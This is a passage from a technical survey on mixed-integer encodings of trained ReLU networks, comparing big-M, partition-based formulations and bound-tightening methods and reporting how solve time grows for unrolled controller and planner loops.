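*Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a compromise between the big-M and extended formulations. It divides a neuron's inputs into P groups and splits each group's weighted sum, instead of each input, into an active and an inactive part. This adds P continuous variables per neuron per step and no binaries. The relaxation is the same as big-M's when P = 1 and the same as the extended formulation's when each input has its own group. Splitting a group always tightens the relaxation. Using P groups is equivalent to choosing in advance the 2^P of the 2^k cuts above whose subset I consists of whole groups.

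The choice of which inputs to group together also matters. Suppose a neuron has four inputs between 0 and 1 with weights 1, 1, 100 and 100. Pairing each small weight with a large one nearly reproduces the tightest constraints on the two large terms but barely constrains the small ones. Pairing equal weights treats all four inputs equally. Grouping similar weights works better when a neuron has many more inputs than groups. Tsay and colleagues sort the inputs by weight and cut the list into equal groups, which beat random grouping in their tests. When the groups were badly chosen and the bounds were well tightened, plain big-M was faster than the grouped encoding.

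The main tests were on image classifiers, with a limit of one hour per problem. On 100 problems for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, big-M solved 38, two groups solved 59 and four groups solved 48. For a network of the same shape trained on color photographs, the numbers were 62, 69 and 85. More groups are not always better. On an easy set, which all three versions solved completely, four groups took 84 seconds on average, compared with 58 for big-M and 43 for two groups. Easy problems need few branches, so pruning saves little, while the linear program in every branch takes longer to solve with more groups. In one set of checks on a convolutional network, four groups solved 68 problems and big-M solved 80. Performance generally declined again from about seven groups.

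Each group needs bounds on its weighted sum, and these bounds can capture dependencies between inputs that separate bounds on each input miss. In the running example, a single group containing both inputs of the dynamics neuron has the sum x_0 − p_0, whose true range of −1 to 0 gives the tight constants and the exact bound on x_1. Putting each input in its own group and using only their separate ranges gives a bound of 1.0. For this reason, whenever Tsay and colleagues tightened bounds by optimization, they kept the bounds on the whole sum in every version.

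For controllers, the benefit of grouping seems modest compared with that of better constants. Sosnin and Tsay also computed constants by optimizing over the relaxation. With these constants, the average gap for the six-layer controllers over four steps was about 5,000% using the big-M relaxation, 4,200% with two groups and 3,100% with four, compared with 40% using exact constants.

### Positive and negative parts in HD-MILP-Plan

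The first version of HD-MILP-Plan, the planner of Wu and colleagues, used one large M for every neuron. A second version bounds each neuron's output in a way that doesn't involve M. It first computes bounds on the states and control inputs, then splits each of these variables that can change sign into a positive and a negative part:

x = x⁺ + x⁻, with x⁺ ≥ 0 and x⁻ ≤ 0.

A binary variable forces either x⁺ or x⁻, the positive and negative parts of an input x, to be zero. A ReLU's output can't exceed the sum of the positive terms in its pre-activation, so the planner adds this bound as an inequality for every neuron. The sum contains x⁺ for each positive input weight, x⁻ for each negative one, and the outputs of earlier neurons with positive weights. It should include the bias only if the bias is positive, because a negative bias could push the sum below zero and make valid inputs infeasible.

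For the dynamics neuron of the running example, u_0 is never positive, so the inequality is q_0 ≤ x_0⁺ + 0.5. Since x_0⁺ is at most 2, this gives q_0 ≤ 2.5 and x_1 ≤ 2. This bound on x_1 is much tighter than the 4.75 from M = 10 but looser than the 1.0 from interval constants, so the inequality does not tighten the bound once each neuron has its own constants, even crude ones.

The number of extra variables doesn't depend on the number of neurons. Each state or control input that can change sign adds one binary variable per step, plus variables for the two parts of that state or input, and each neuron adds one inequality. Wu and colleagues found the second version much faster on the vehicle task, whose network has two hidden layers. It wasn't faster on the reservoirs and the heated building, whose networks have one hidden layer each, because computing the bounds took more time than the tighter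 relaxation saved.

None of these alternatives has displaced big-M. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) still describes it as the most widely used formulation, and *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) attributes its popularity to its simplicity. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites newer methods that keep the formulation but rewrite the trained network as one that computes the same function with smaller big-M constants and fewer binary variables.

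## Computing bounds through the networks and through time

Bound tightening means finding narrow, valid ranges for the pre-activations before solving the main program. Each range depends on the ones before it, so the computation follows the order of the loop, through the controller's layers at step 0, the dynamics network's layers, then step 1 and so on. Methods that account for more of the dependencies between neurons take longer.

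### Interval propagation

The cheapest method lets every input of a layer vary freely within its own range. If the ranges have centers μ and radii r, then the pre-activations have

center Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU raises any negative end of a range to 0, and the next layer repeats the calculation. Bounding a network this way takes about as much work as running it twice.

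In the running example, this calculation gives the interval constants of the original program. It puts x_1 in [−0.5, 2] and leaves both neurons at step 1 uncertain, although the true range of x_1 is [−0.5, 0].

Interval bounds on a network's first layer are exact if the inputs form a box, as Tjeng and colleagues point out, because the inputs can then vary independently. In later layers, interval propagation ignores the dependencies between inputs. Feedback makes the resulting error worse because a controller works by cancelling part of the state. Take the plant x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t with a controller that outputs −0.5x_t. The state halves at every step, but interval propagation treats x_t and u_t as independent and multiplies the radius by 1.5. Starting from [−1, 1], the true radius after ten steps is about 0.001, while the interval bound gives about 58.

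Interval bounds are tighter when the starting region is small. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) divides the state space into small cells, computes interval bounds for each cell and then encodes the ReLUs exactly. However, the number of cells needed grows quickly with the number of state variables.

A planner can narrow its intervals without extra work by substituting the values it already knows. *Decision-Focused Learning for Neural Network-Constrained HVAC Scheduling* (2025) separates a neuron's inputs into unknown variables and known parameters, and shows that the amount of narrowing depends on the parameters' share of the total weight. In the planning version of the running example, the first pre-activation lies in [−1.5, 0.5] if the measured state is −1, but the range would be [−1.5, 3.5] if the bounds had to cover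 every state from −1 to 2.

### Linear bound propagation

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which carries linear functions through the network instead of numbers. It encloses each uncertain ReLU between two lines. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle from the linear relaxation, and the lower line is a = 0 or a = z, whichever fits better.

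To bound a pre-activation from above, CROWN writes it as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. It replaces each output that has a positive weight with its upper line and each output that has a negative weight with its lower line. This gives a linear function of the previous layer's pre-activations, and CROWN repeats the substitution back to the network's input. The upper bound is the maximum of the resulting linear function over the input box, which has a simple formula.

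For the dynamics neuron, z_0 = x_0 − p_0 + 0.5. The output p_0 has a negative weight, so the upper bound uses its lower line, p_0 ≥ x_0:

z_0 ≤ x_0 − x_0 + 0.5 = 0.5

The lower bound uses the upper line, p_0 ≤ 2(x_0 + 1)/3:

z_0 ≥ x_0 − 2(x_0 + 1)/3 + 0.5 = x_0/3 − 1/6 ≥ −0.5

Both bounds are exact because the terms in x_0 cancelled before any number was substituted for x_0. With this range, q_0 lies between 0 and 0.5z_0 + 0.25, so x_1 lies between −0.5 and 0. Both neurons at step 1 are then stable, so the constraints for that step reduce to u_1 = 0 and x_2 = x_1, and the program needs two binary variables instead of four.

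Bounds get looser over longer loops, since each uncertain neuron on the way back to the input can add slack. Shen and colleagues found that bounds carried through many copies of a learned plant became too loose to discard any part of the search. Computation also grows with the square of the number of layers, because CROWN needs ranges for all the earlier neurons before it can bound a later one. CROWN is still fast by the standards of optimization. Zhang and colleagues used it to bound a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

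The lower line may have any slope between 0 and 1. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of all neurons by gradient descent to tighten the final bound. Any slopes in this range give a valid bound, so the descent can stop at any time.

### Linear programs

A linear program can find the tightest bound that the relaxation allows. For each uncertain neuron, we maximize and minimize its pre-activation, subject to the relaxed constraints of all earlier layers and steps. The order of the neurons matters because each program uses the constants of the neurons before it. In the running example, the relaxation's bound on x_1 drops from 1.0 to 0 if we tighten z_0 first.

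This takes up to 2(N_π + N_g)T linear programs. With 200 neurons per step and ten steps, that is 4,000 programs, the last of which are nearly as large as the relaxation of the whole problem. Neurons in the same layer don't depend on each other, so a computer can solve their programs in parallel. The solver works to a numerical tolerance, so widening each bound slightly before using it as a constant is prudent.

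Many of the linear programs for computing bounds are unnecessary, because once a neuron's sign is certain, a narrower range would not improve its encoding. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with intervals and use linear programming only for neurons whose sign the intervals leave open. In their test on a digit classifier, this cut the average time for computing bounds from 7.7 to 3.4 seconds without slowing the solution of the main program.

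*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) covers 1,080 trained networks. On problems solved with both kinds of constants, programs with tightened constants took 0.57 times as long to solve as those with interval constants (geometric mean). Tightening did not substantially increase the number of problems solved within the time limit.

The faster methods also cannot produce tighter bounds than linear programming can. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) put the existing relaxation-based methods in one framework and computed the best bounds possible within it, using more than 22 years of processor time. On image classifiers, these bounds were not much better than those of the existing methods. A fully optimized α-CROWN reaches the same limit. Tighter bounds require either a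 relaxation that treats a neuron's inputs separately, such as the grouped encoding of Tsay and colleagues, or the binary variables themselves.

### Full mixed-integer programs

If we keep the binary variables in the tightening problems, the solver finds the exact range of every pre-activation. But each problem is NP-hard, and bounding a neuron at the last time step can be as hard as solving the original problem.

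The solver doesn't have to finish. While it maximizes a pre-activation, branch and bound maintains an upper limit on the maximum, and this limit is a valid constant whenever the search stops. The search can also end as soon as the limit falls to zero, since the neuron is then certainly inactive. Minimization likewise maintains a valid lower limit, and the search can end once that limit reaches zero, since the neuron is then certainly active.

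Wu and colleagues use such time-limited programs in their planner HD-MILP-Plan to bound only the states and control inputs, which are usually far fewer than the neurons. The programs include all the planning constraints, even those on later steps and the goal, so they can rule out values that the loop could reach but no acceptable plan would use.

Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, asked whether exact ranges are worth the effort. They trained 96 digit classifiers with four architectures and compared the bounds at the last layer. Linear programs gave bounds close to the exact ones, off by a factor of two at worst, in a network with ten layers of 100 neurons. But the relative error grew exponentially from layer to layer, so the bounds may become too loose when a loop is unrolled over many time steps.

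Badilla and colleagues then used the bounds in robustness checks with a one-hour limit. The solver solved the most problems to optimality with exact bounds. If a result within 1% of the optimum is good enough, linear programming bounds did better overall, though exact bounds were still best for the deepest networks. In shallow networks, even a bound cruder than interval propagation worked about as well as the others. They recommend linear programming as a rule of thumb.

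### A rolling window

*Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the binaries but includes only a few layers in each problem, ending with the layer being bounded. With a window of two layers, the problem for layer 2 starts at the input. The problem for layer 3 starts at the outputs of layer 1, which may take any value in the ranges already computed, and later layers follow the same pattern. The problems stop growing with depth, but each one ignores dependencies created by layers before its window.

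They tested the method on 85 robustness problems for digit classifiers with about 756 hidden neurons on average. Intervals left 634 neurons uncertain, CROWN 302, α-CROWN 269, and both the windowed and the full mixed-integer programs 102. The average width of the ranges fell from 2,028 with intervals to 96 with CROWN, 54 with α-CROWN, 12.9 with the full programs and 12.4 with the windowed ones. In principle the full programs can't give wider ranges than the windowed ones, but they did here because each program had a limit of 30 seconds, and the larger ones had made less progress by then.

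With a total limit of 20 minutes, the solver settled 37 of the 85 problems using interval bounds, 62 using CROWN, 79 using the full programs and 80 using the window. Windowed tightening took 90 seconds on average, compared with 3.5 for CROWN, but the final program then took 65 seconds instead of 346. The tightening ran on 512 processor threads, so it would be much less worthwhile on an ordinary workstation. With short time limits, the fast methods settled more problems.

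The window has to be long enough. On one difficult problem, a two-layer window made no neurons stable in the third and fourth layers, while a three-layer window did almost as well as the full programs.

In an unrolled loop, the state enters the dynamics network both directly and through the controller. To preserve the link between a state and the controller's response to it, a window has to cover at least the whole controller and the part of the dynamics network under study. In the running example, a window that contains the dynamics neuron but not the controller's leaves x_0 and p_0 independent and gives the same [−2.5, 2.5] as intervals, while a window that starts at x_0 and includes both neurons gives the exact range.

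### Fixing binaries in advance

In their tool for agents with memory, Hosseini and colleagues carry bounds from one time step to the next, then replace ReLU(z) with z or 0 wherever the bounds determine the sign of z. They call this adaptive splitting, but it is the same removal of stable neurons that reduced the running example from four binary variables to two. It sped up their Lunar Lander checks.

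Their own example shows why bounds and the MILP work well together. A small recurrent network has two inputs, x_1 and x_2, each between 0 and 1 (the subscripts here number the inputs, not the time steps). It updates its output by

h_t = ReLU(ReLU(x_2 − x_1) − ReLU(x_1 + x_2) + h_{t−1}), with h_0 = 0.

Interval propagation gives upper bounds of 1, 2 and 3 for the first three outputs, which proves h_2 ≤ 2 but not h_3 ≤ 2. Bounds too loose to prove the property can still make the exact program smaller. Here, the middle ReLU is the stable neuron from the earlier example, so it needs no binary. Solving the remaining program shows that the output is always 0, since x_2 − x_1 can't exceed x_1 + x_2.

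### Eight ways to bound the same controllers

Sosnin and Tsay compared all these methods on the loops described earlier, which combine a linear plant with 100 six-layer and 100 single-layer controllers over four steps. They had trained each controller on 30,000 samples to imitate a model predictive controller. They gave the solver one hour per problem.

For the six-layer controllers, the averages were:

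| Method | Relaxation gap | Bounding time (s) | Solve time (s) | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2,217,424% | 0.03 | 996 | 76 |
| CROWN | 463,992% | 1.4 | 933 | 73 |
| α-CROWN | 8,302% | 65 | 572 | 82 |
| Linear programs, big-M | 5,016% | 9.4 | 423 | 86 |
| Linear programs, two groups | 4,168% | 38 | 345 | 86 |
| Linear programs, four groups | 3,134% | 85 | 272 | 96 |
| Mixed-integer, one layer at a time | 66,960% | 1.7 | 809 | 76 |
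| Mixed-integer, full | 40% | 1,126 | 5.7 | 100 |

For the single-layer controllers, the solver finished all 100 problems with every method:

| Method | Relaxation gap | Bounding time (s) | Solve time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 15,089% | 0.03 | 63 |
| CROWN | 850% | 0.5 | 76 |
| α-CROWN | 338% | 4.0 | 50 |
| Linear programs, big-M | 293% | 3.6 | 44 |
| Linear programs, two groups | 236% | 16 | 33 |
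| Linear programs, four groups | 195% | 36 | 30 |
| Mixed-integer, one layer at a time | 12,927% | 0.5 | 65 |
| Mixed-integer, full | 25% | 431 | 7.8 |

The solve times cover only the problems that every method solved, so for the six-layer controllers they leave out the hardest cases and probably understate the value of tight bounds.

In the six-layer networks, the gap with CROWN bounds is about a fifth of the gap with interval bounds, yet the solver finished three fewer problems with CROWN. A gap of several hundred thousand percent is evidently no more useful than one of two million percent. α-CROWN ran for a fixed 20 iterations and took seven times as long as the linear programs without matching their bounds, although the two methods would agree if α-CROWN ran to convergence. Tightening the bounds one layer at a time helped little.

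Only the full mixed-integer programs produced state ranges that shrank over time, as they should when a controller steers the plant toward a set point. With every other method, the ranges grew exponentially.

Sosnin and Tsay also ran a test without unrolling, in which the solver looked for the largest difference between the network and the controller it imitates. Full mixed-integer tightening took about 5 seconds for the six-layer networks. It cut the average solve time from 1,238 to 885 seconds and raised the number of problems solved from 67 to 73. They attribute the smaller effect to the encoding of the original controller, which makes up much of the program and doesn't benefit from tighter bounds on the network.

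### From a linear plant to a learned one

All eight methods also work when the plant is a ReLU network, because the unrolled loop is still one ReLU network. The ranking by tightness should mostly hold too, because a linear program can't give a looser bound than CROWN if both start from the same ranges, and a full mixed-integer program can't give a looser bound than either.

These times and gaps will not carry over to learned dynamics. The relaxation represents a linear plant exactly, so in Sosnin and Tsay's study all the slack came from the controller. A dynamics network adds uncertain neurons and more layers at every step. If it had 100 neurons, the number of tightening problems over four steps would rise from 480 to 1,280, and the later problems would contain the binaries of both networks from all earlier steps. Full mixed-integer tightening already took 19 minutes with 60 neurons per step,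 so for a learned plant it will often be practical only with time limits or windows.

It is less clear where to use limited computing time. Badilla and colleagues suggest fast bounding methods for the first layers, linear programs for the middle layers and mixed-integer programs for the deepest layers, where linear programs give the loosest bounds. Sosnin and Tsay mention the opposite order, with tight methods early and fast ones later. Neither group tested its suggestion. For an unrolled loop the second seems more promising, because the early problems are small and the bounds at every later step depend on theirs, though it won't stop new looseness from accumulating near the end of the horizon.

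### When costly bounds pay off

When the bounds are used for only one question, a method between the loosest and the tightest usually gives the shortest total time. For the six-layer controllers, bounding and solving together take about 996 seconds with intervals, 357 with four-group linear programs and 1,132 with full mixed-integer programs. For the single-layer controllers, the totals are 63, 66 and 439 seconds, and plain big-M linear programs are fastest at 47 seconds.

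But the bounds depend on the networks, the starting set and the time step, so the same constants serve for every unsafe set and every direction in which an engineer wants to bound the reachable states. After full mixed-integer tightening, each further question about a six-layer controller takes an average of about 6 seconds instead of 272. At these average times, computing the exact bounds saves time overall from the fourth question on for the six-layer controller, and from the 19th for the single-layer controllers.

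If the tightening includes the state variables, it yields a box around the reachable states at each step. The loop is safe at any step where that box does not intersect the unsafe set, and no further solving is needed to show this. Extending the horizon requires new bounds only for the added steps, since all the earlier bounds can be reused.

Bounds that draw on the constraints of one question, as Wu and colleagues' do, are valid only for that question. Bounds for a large starting set remain valid for any part of it, but they may be much looser than necessary. When Tjeng and colleagues computed one set of bounds for all possible images and reused it for small regions around individual images, the average solve time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds. The same trade-off applies to an MPC that computes its constants once for all allowed states, and updating at least the intervals after each measurement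 takes almost no computation.

### Bounds taken from data

One shortcut is to take l and u from recorded data, as Liu and colleagues do for planning. This takes little computation, and the ranges are narrow because real data reflect the dependencies between neurons.

For verification, the shortcut can produce a false proof. Suppose the recorded starts in the running example lie between −0.3 and 2, although the starting set goes down to −1. The controller neuron then gets l = −0.3. When the neuron is inactive, the constraint p_0 ≤ x_0 − l(1 − s_0) becomes 0 ≤ x_0 + 0.3, so the program excludes every start below −0.3 without warning. If the states x ≤ −0.4 are unsafe, the solver reports that the loop can't reach them at step 1, even though the start x_0 = −1 leads to −0.5.

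More data make such an error less likely but can't rule it out, because the largest value in a sample can't exceed the true maximum and usually falls short of it. Shen and colleagues also take ranges from samples. They accept that these ranges may be too narrow because they use them only to guide a search for good plans.

Samples are useful in verification for checking computed bounds. If a simulated pre-activation falls outside its computed range, the bounds contain a mistake. When the samples nearly fill the range, tightening the bounds further would gain little.

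### State boxes

Restricting the state at every step to a box, x_min ≤ x_t ≤ x_max, also narrows the ranges. This is legitimate in MPC because the solver chooses the inputs and the limits are part of the task, so a plan that breaks them is unacceptable. All the bounds may therefore assume that the state stays in the box.

In verification nobody chooses the inputs, and the check should find trajectories that leave the box. For example, suppose the loop is x_{t+1} = 2x_t, starts lie between 0.5 and 1, and states x ≥ 3.5 are unsafe. The start x_0 = 1 reaches 4 after two steps. If the program also requires x_t ≤ 3 at every step, it has no solution, and the loop wrongly appears safe. The same requirement can also exclude trajectories that leave the box and later return to an unsafe state inside it. Sosnin and Tsay correctly limit the state in their MPC problem and set no limits after the start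 in their reachability problem.

A box can still be used in a proof if we first show that no trajectory leaves it. The starting set must lie inside the box. Then, for t = 1, 2, …, T, we maximize and minimize each coordinate of x_t, assuming the box for x_0 to x_{t−1} but not for x_t. If every result is within the limits, no trajectory can leave, because the check at its first step outside the box would have failed. The box constraints then exclude no trajectories, so we can use them to compute bounds. In the doubling loop, the check passes at step 1, where the maximum is 2, and fails at step 2, where it is 4.

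One step is enough if the box is an inductive invariant, as the starting set [−1, 2] is in the running example, because the constraint is then valid at all later steps.

If a physical stop keeps a cart from moving past the end of its track, the model should clip the cart's position with ReLUs, as it would clip a motor's torque. The trajectory then continues from the stop, whereas a box constraint on the position would remove it from the program.

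## How solve time grows with neurons and steps

The program's size grows linearly with the horizon, but the search can grow exponentially, because U uncertain neurons allow up to 2^U combinations of binary values. With 20 uncertain neurons per step, one step allows up to about a million combinations, and ten steps allow up to 2^200, although the program is only ten times as large. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out that, in ReLU networks, tightening the bounds enough to make a neuron stable halves this worst case.

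### Why the problem is NP-complete

Deciding whether a loop can reach a target set in a given number of steps is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, and that every other problem whose solutions are quick to check can be rewritten as this one. No known algorithm solves every instance in less than exponential time.

For the quick check, Akintunde and colleagues take a starting state as the proposed solution and simulate the loop. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that the same argument for single networks doesn't show that a short solution exists, since a real number can have endlessly many digits. They instead use the activation pattern, one on-off value per neuron, as the proposed solution. With the pattern fixed, a linear program finds a matching input or proves that there is none. If the linear program has a solution,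 it also has one with a moderate number of digits. Their proof also implies that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is limited, however many inputs the network has.

The other half of the proof starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Sälzer and Lange give each variable a network input between 0 and 1 and build one hidden layer from two kinds of terms:

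For each variable x: ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2)

For each clause, here "A or B or not C": ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C))

The variable term is 1/2 if x is 0 or 1 and smaller in between. For inputs of 0 and 1, the clause term is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The network adds up the variable terms and subtracts the clause terms. With k variables, the output can't exceed k/2, and it equals k/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. An algorithm that decides whether the network ever outputs k/2 can therefore solve 3SAT.

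Akintunde and colleagues extend the hardness result from a network to a closed loop by using a network of this type as the controller and a plant that copies the control input into the state. The problem is therefore NP-hard even for one time step and one hidden layer. But the proof relies on networks built to be difficult, and a trained controller may be much easier to check.

### A pendulum from one step to eight

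Akintunde and colleagues tested their tool, NSVerify, on their pendulum model. The model uses ReLU networks for the sine and cosine and has 246 binary variables per step. The controller has to hold the pendulum upright. Each time step lasts 0.05 seconds, and angles are in radians from vertical.

The first queries cover a single step of a pendulum that leans left and is already falling left. The solver looked for a starting state from which the leftward velocity reaches 0.2, and found one at an angle of −0.049 and a velocity of −0.165. There the controller applies a torque of −0.018, which pushes the pendulum slightly in the wrong direction. The printed starting range, −π/8 to −π/16, doesn't contain this angle, but it is probably a misprint, since −0.049 is −π/64. The mirror-image query on the right has no solution, so the controller treats the two sides differently. Each query took about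 50 milliseconds.

For longer horizons, the pendulum starts between 0 and π/64 to the right, with a velocity between 0 and 0.3 that carries it further right. The query is whether its angle can still be at least ε after a given number of steps. For ε = π/100 and two steps, the solver returned a start at 0.049 with velocity 0.115. The controller pushes back with torques of −1.54 and −0.93, but the angle is still 0.037, because two steps are too few. Akintunde and colleagues tried four values of ε, from π/500 to π/70:

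| Steps | Binaries | Shortest time (s) | Longest time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 492 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 738 | 0.34 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 984 | 1.46 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 1,230 | 3.01 | 8.26 |
| 6 | 1,476 | 16.9 | 20.3 |
| 7 | 1,722 | 29.1 | 70.0 |
| 8 | 1,968 | 77.4 | 149.8 |

On average, each extra step roughly tripled the solve time. In the worst case, each step would multiply it by 2^246. The observed growth is far slower, but if it continued, 20 steps would take more than a year. At eight steps, the slowest query took almost twice as long as the fastest, although the programs differ only in the value of ε.

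### Three encodings of a lunar lander

Growth per step also depends on how the program represents the controller. Hosseini and colleagues compared three encodings of a Lunar Lander controller with two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. They checked whether the lander's tilt is below π/30, π/20 or π/10 after a given number of steps, with a limit of 10,000 seconds. The ranges below cover the three angles, in seconds:

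| Steps | Rebuilt as a feedforward network | Direct encoding | Direct encoding with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 5.8–6.7 | at most 0.1 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 10 | no result | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

With each added step, solve time more than quadrupled for the rebuilt version and nearly doubled for the direct encoding. The rebuilt version timed out from step 6 on.

*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) introduced the rebuilt encoding. A recurrent controller has a memory h_t, which it computes from the latest observation and h_{t−1}. To obtain the action at step 3, the tool builds a feedforward network that takes all three observations and computes h_1, h_2 and h_3. For step 4 it builds another network that takes four observations and computes h_1, h_2 and h_3 again before h_4. An encoding of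 ten steps therefore contains 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 copies of each recurrent layer instead of 10. Each network also uses extra neurons in every layer to carry forward the observations it hasn't used yet.

For a pendulum controller with 16 recurrent neurons, the program grew from 273 variables at one step to 11,130 at eight. Adding 273 per step would have given 2,184. A more compact variant, which passes on raw observations instead of processed ones, had 4,970 variables at eight steps. Both counts grow as the cube of the number of steps.

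*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) avoids this by passing the memory from step to step as variables, so the number of variables is again proportional to the number of steps.

The third encoding also removes the binary variables for stable neurons. Bounds alone settled all the queries for one and two steps. Hosseini and colleagues report a speedup of around ten times over the direct encoding at longer horizons, but their timings show a speedup of about four times at ten steps and 1.5 times at five. In another test, with two or four agents moving toward landmarks, solve time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

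### 16,000 binaries in 33 seconds

So far, programs with more steps have mostly taken longer. Across different tasks, the number of binaries is a poor guide to solve time. Say, Sanner and Thiébaux (2019), in *Reward Potentials for Planning with Learned Neural Network Transition Models*, planned over much longer horizons than the tests above, using the reservoirs, buildings and vehicles of HD-MILP-Plan. They gave the solver CPLEX 6,000 seconds per problem on a laptop. A node in the last column is one subproblem of branch and bound, with its own linear relaxation:

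| Task | Hidden neurons | Steps | Binaries | Time (s) | Nodes closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 reservoirs | 32 | 500 | 16,000 | 33 | 1 |
| 4 reservoirs | 32 | 500 | 16,000 | 301 | 1,236 |
| 3 rooms | 32 | 100 | 3,200 | 260 | 289,529 |
| 6 rooms | 32 | 100 | 3,200 | limit | 648,207 |
| Vehicle, 8 by 8 map | 32 + 32 | 100 | 6,400 | limit, no plan | 27,622 |
| Vehicle, 10 by 10 map | 32 + 32 | 100 | 6,400 | limit, no plan | 35,176 |

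The largest program, with three reservoirs and 16,000 binaries, was the quickest to solve. The solver found the optimal plan and proved it optimal at the first node, without branching. The three-room building has a network of the same shape and a fifth as many binaries, but took eight times as long. With six rooms, the solver ran out of time, but it had found a plan within about 0.1% of the best possible reward. It found no plan for either vehicle.

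Solve time is roughly the number of branch-and-bound nodes multiplied by the time per node. The three-room program averages about 0.001 seconds per node but needs very many nodes. The reservoir programs need few nodes, but each takes longer, averaging about 0.25 seconds with four reservoirs. The vehicle programs are also slow at each node, averaging about 0.2 seconds for the smaller task, and tens of thousands of nodes were not enough.

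### What makes one program harder than another

The vehicle's network is the only one with two hidden layers, so depth may explain its solve time. Measurements on single networks partly support this. Schwan and colleagues found that the time to verify a controller rose exponentially with both the number of hidden layers and the number of neurons per layer. They still favor deep networks, because depth adds more representational power than width, so a deep network may need fewer neurons for the same task. *Mixed Integer Neural Inverse Design* (2021), which uses networks to choose ink combinations, also reports longer times for more layers (6 to 12, with 50 neurons each) and for a wider single layer (100 to 400 neurons). Sosnin and Tsay's controllers were harder to analyze with 60 neurons in six layers than with 60 in one. But in the power-system tests of *Efficient reformulations of ReLU deep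 neural networks for surrogate modelling*, width affected solve time much more than the number of layers did.

Depth can't explain why three rooms took longer to solve than three reservoirs, because both networks have one hidden layer and the reservoir program chains five times as many copies of its network. The role of depth in the vehicle result is an inference, because Say and colleagues didn't test a vehicle model with a single hidden layer, and the vehicle task differs from the others in more than its network.

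The share of stable neurons affects solve time, though the measurements come from image classifiers. Tjeng and colleagues found that one of two networks with the same architecture but different training took about a hundred times as long to verify as the other. Across their networks, solve time depended less on the total number of ReLUs than on the number that were not provably stable and the number of wrong labels they couldn't rule out in advance. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) reports a similar link between solve time and the number of binary variables. Some programs with few binary variables still took a long time, and the paper does not explain why.

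The three-reservoir program may have needed no branching because many neurons were stable, or because the relaxation was tight near the optimal plan. Say and colleagues don't report how many neurons were stable, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Coupling between steps probably matters as well. If the steps were independent, a solver could handle them one at a time and check at most T·2^N combinations for T steps with N uncertain neurons each, instead of 2^(NT). The steps in a reservoir problem are fairly close to independent, because a planner can keep the water near the middle of its safe range without looking far ahead. A vehicle, however, has to follow a whole route. Say and colleagues limited its inputs to 0.1 per step, so crossing a map of 8 or 10 units takes most or all of the 100 steps, and an early detour affects every later position. This explanation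 is plausible but untested. Schwan and colleagues similarly guess that one of their stability checks was slower than a simpler alternative because it chains several functions together.

The width of the starting set matters because a wider set leaves more neurons uncertain. If a loop has a single starting state and no disturbances, simulating it determines every binary, so no search is needed. Tjeng and colleagues measured the corresponding effect in classifiers, where many neurons became provably stable once the input had to stay close to a given image. The effect on solve time for loops is inferred from these results. The pendulum's starting angles span less than three degrees, so solving from a larger set may take much longer than the times above. In planning, the starting state is known, but the solver still has to search because the inputs are free at every step.

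Solve time also depends on whether the program has a solution, because a safety check can stop at the first violation. The difference was large for the recurrent pendulum controller of Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues. They checked whether the pendulum can lean more than a given angle to the left. For a limit of π/70 and three steps, the solver found a trajectory that starts upright and at rest, in which the controller pushes left at every step and the angle reaches −0.046 radians.

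If the controller kept pushing left, the equations of motion would take the pendulum past π/50 at step 4, π/30 at step 5 and π/10 at step 8. With the more compact encoding, the solve times fall at exactly these steps, from 6.1 seconds to 0.18, from 5.4 to 0.29 and from 32 to 0.69, probably because the longer program had a solution each time and the shorter one didn't. Finding a violation can still be slow, since the π/10 query at step 8 took 693 seconds with the larger encoding, which had only about twice as many variables.

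### Reward potentials

With loose big-M constants, a planner's relaxation overestimates the reward at every step, and the errors add up over the horizon. Say and colleagues reduce this overestimate with reward potentials. They give each neuron j two numbers, v_j^on for when it is active and v_j^off for when it is inactive, such that

Σ_j [v_j^on·s_j + v_j^off·(1 − s_j)] ≥ reward of the step

for every state and input the task allows. Since the same network and limits apply at every step, the planner computes the potentials once, on a program with a single step, and adds a copy of the inequality for each step of the horizon.

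Suppose a network has two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, and the reward is the sum of their outputs. The true reward is |x|, which is never more than 1. With M = 10, the relaxation allows

(x + 10)/2 + (−x + 10)/2 = 10,

or 1,000 over 100 steps. Setting all four potentials to 0.5 satisfies the condition for every on-off pattern. The left side is then always 1, so the relaxed reward is at most 1 per step and 100 in total. Tight big-M constants would do the same in this small case, but the planner uses one large M for all neurons.

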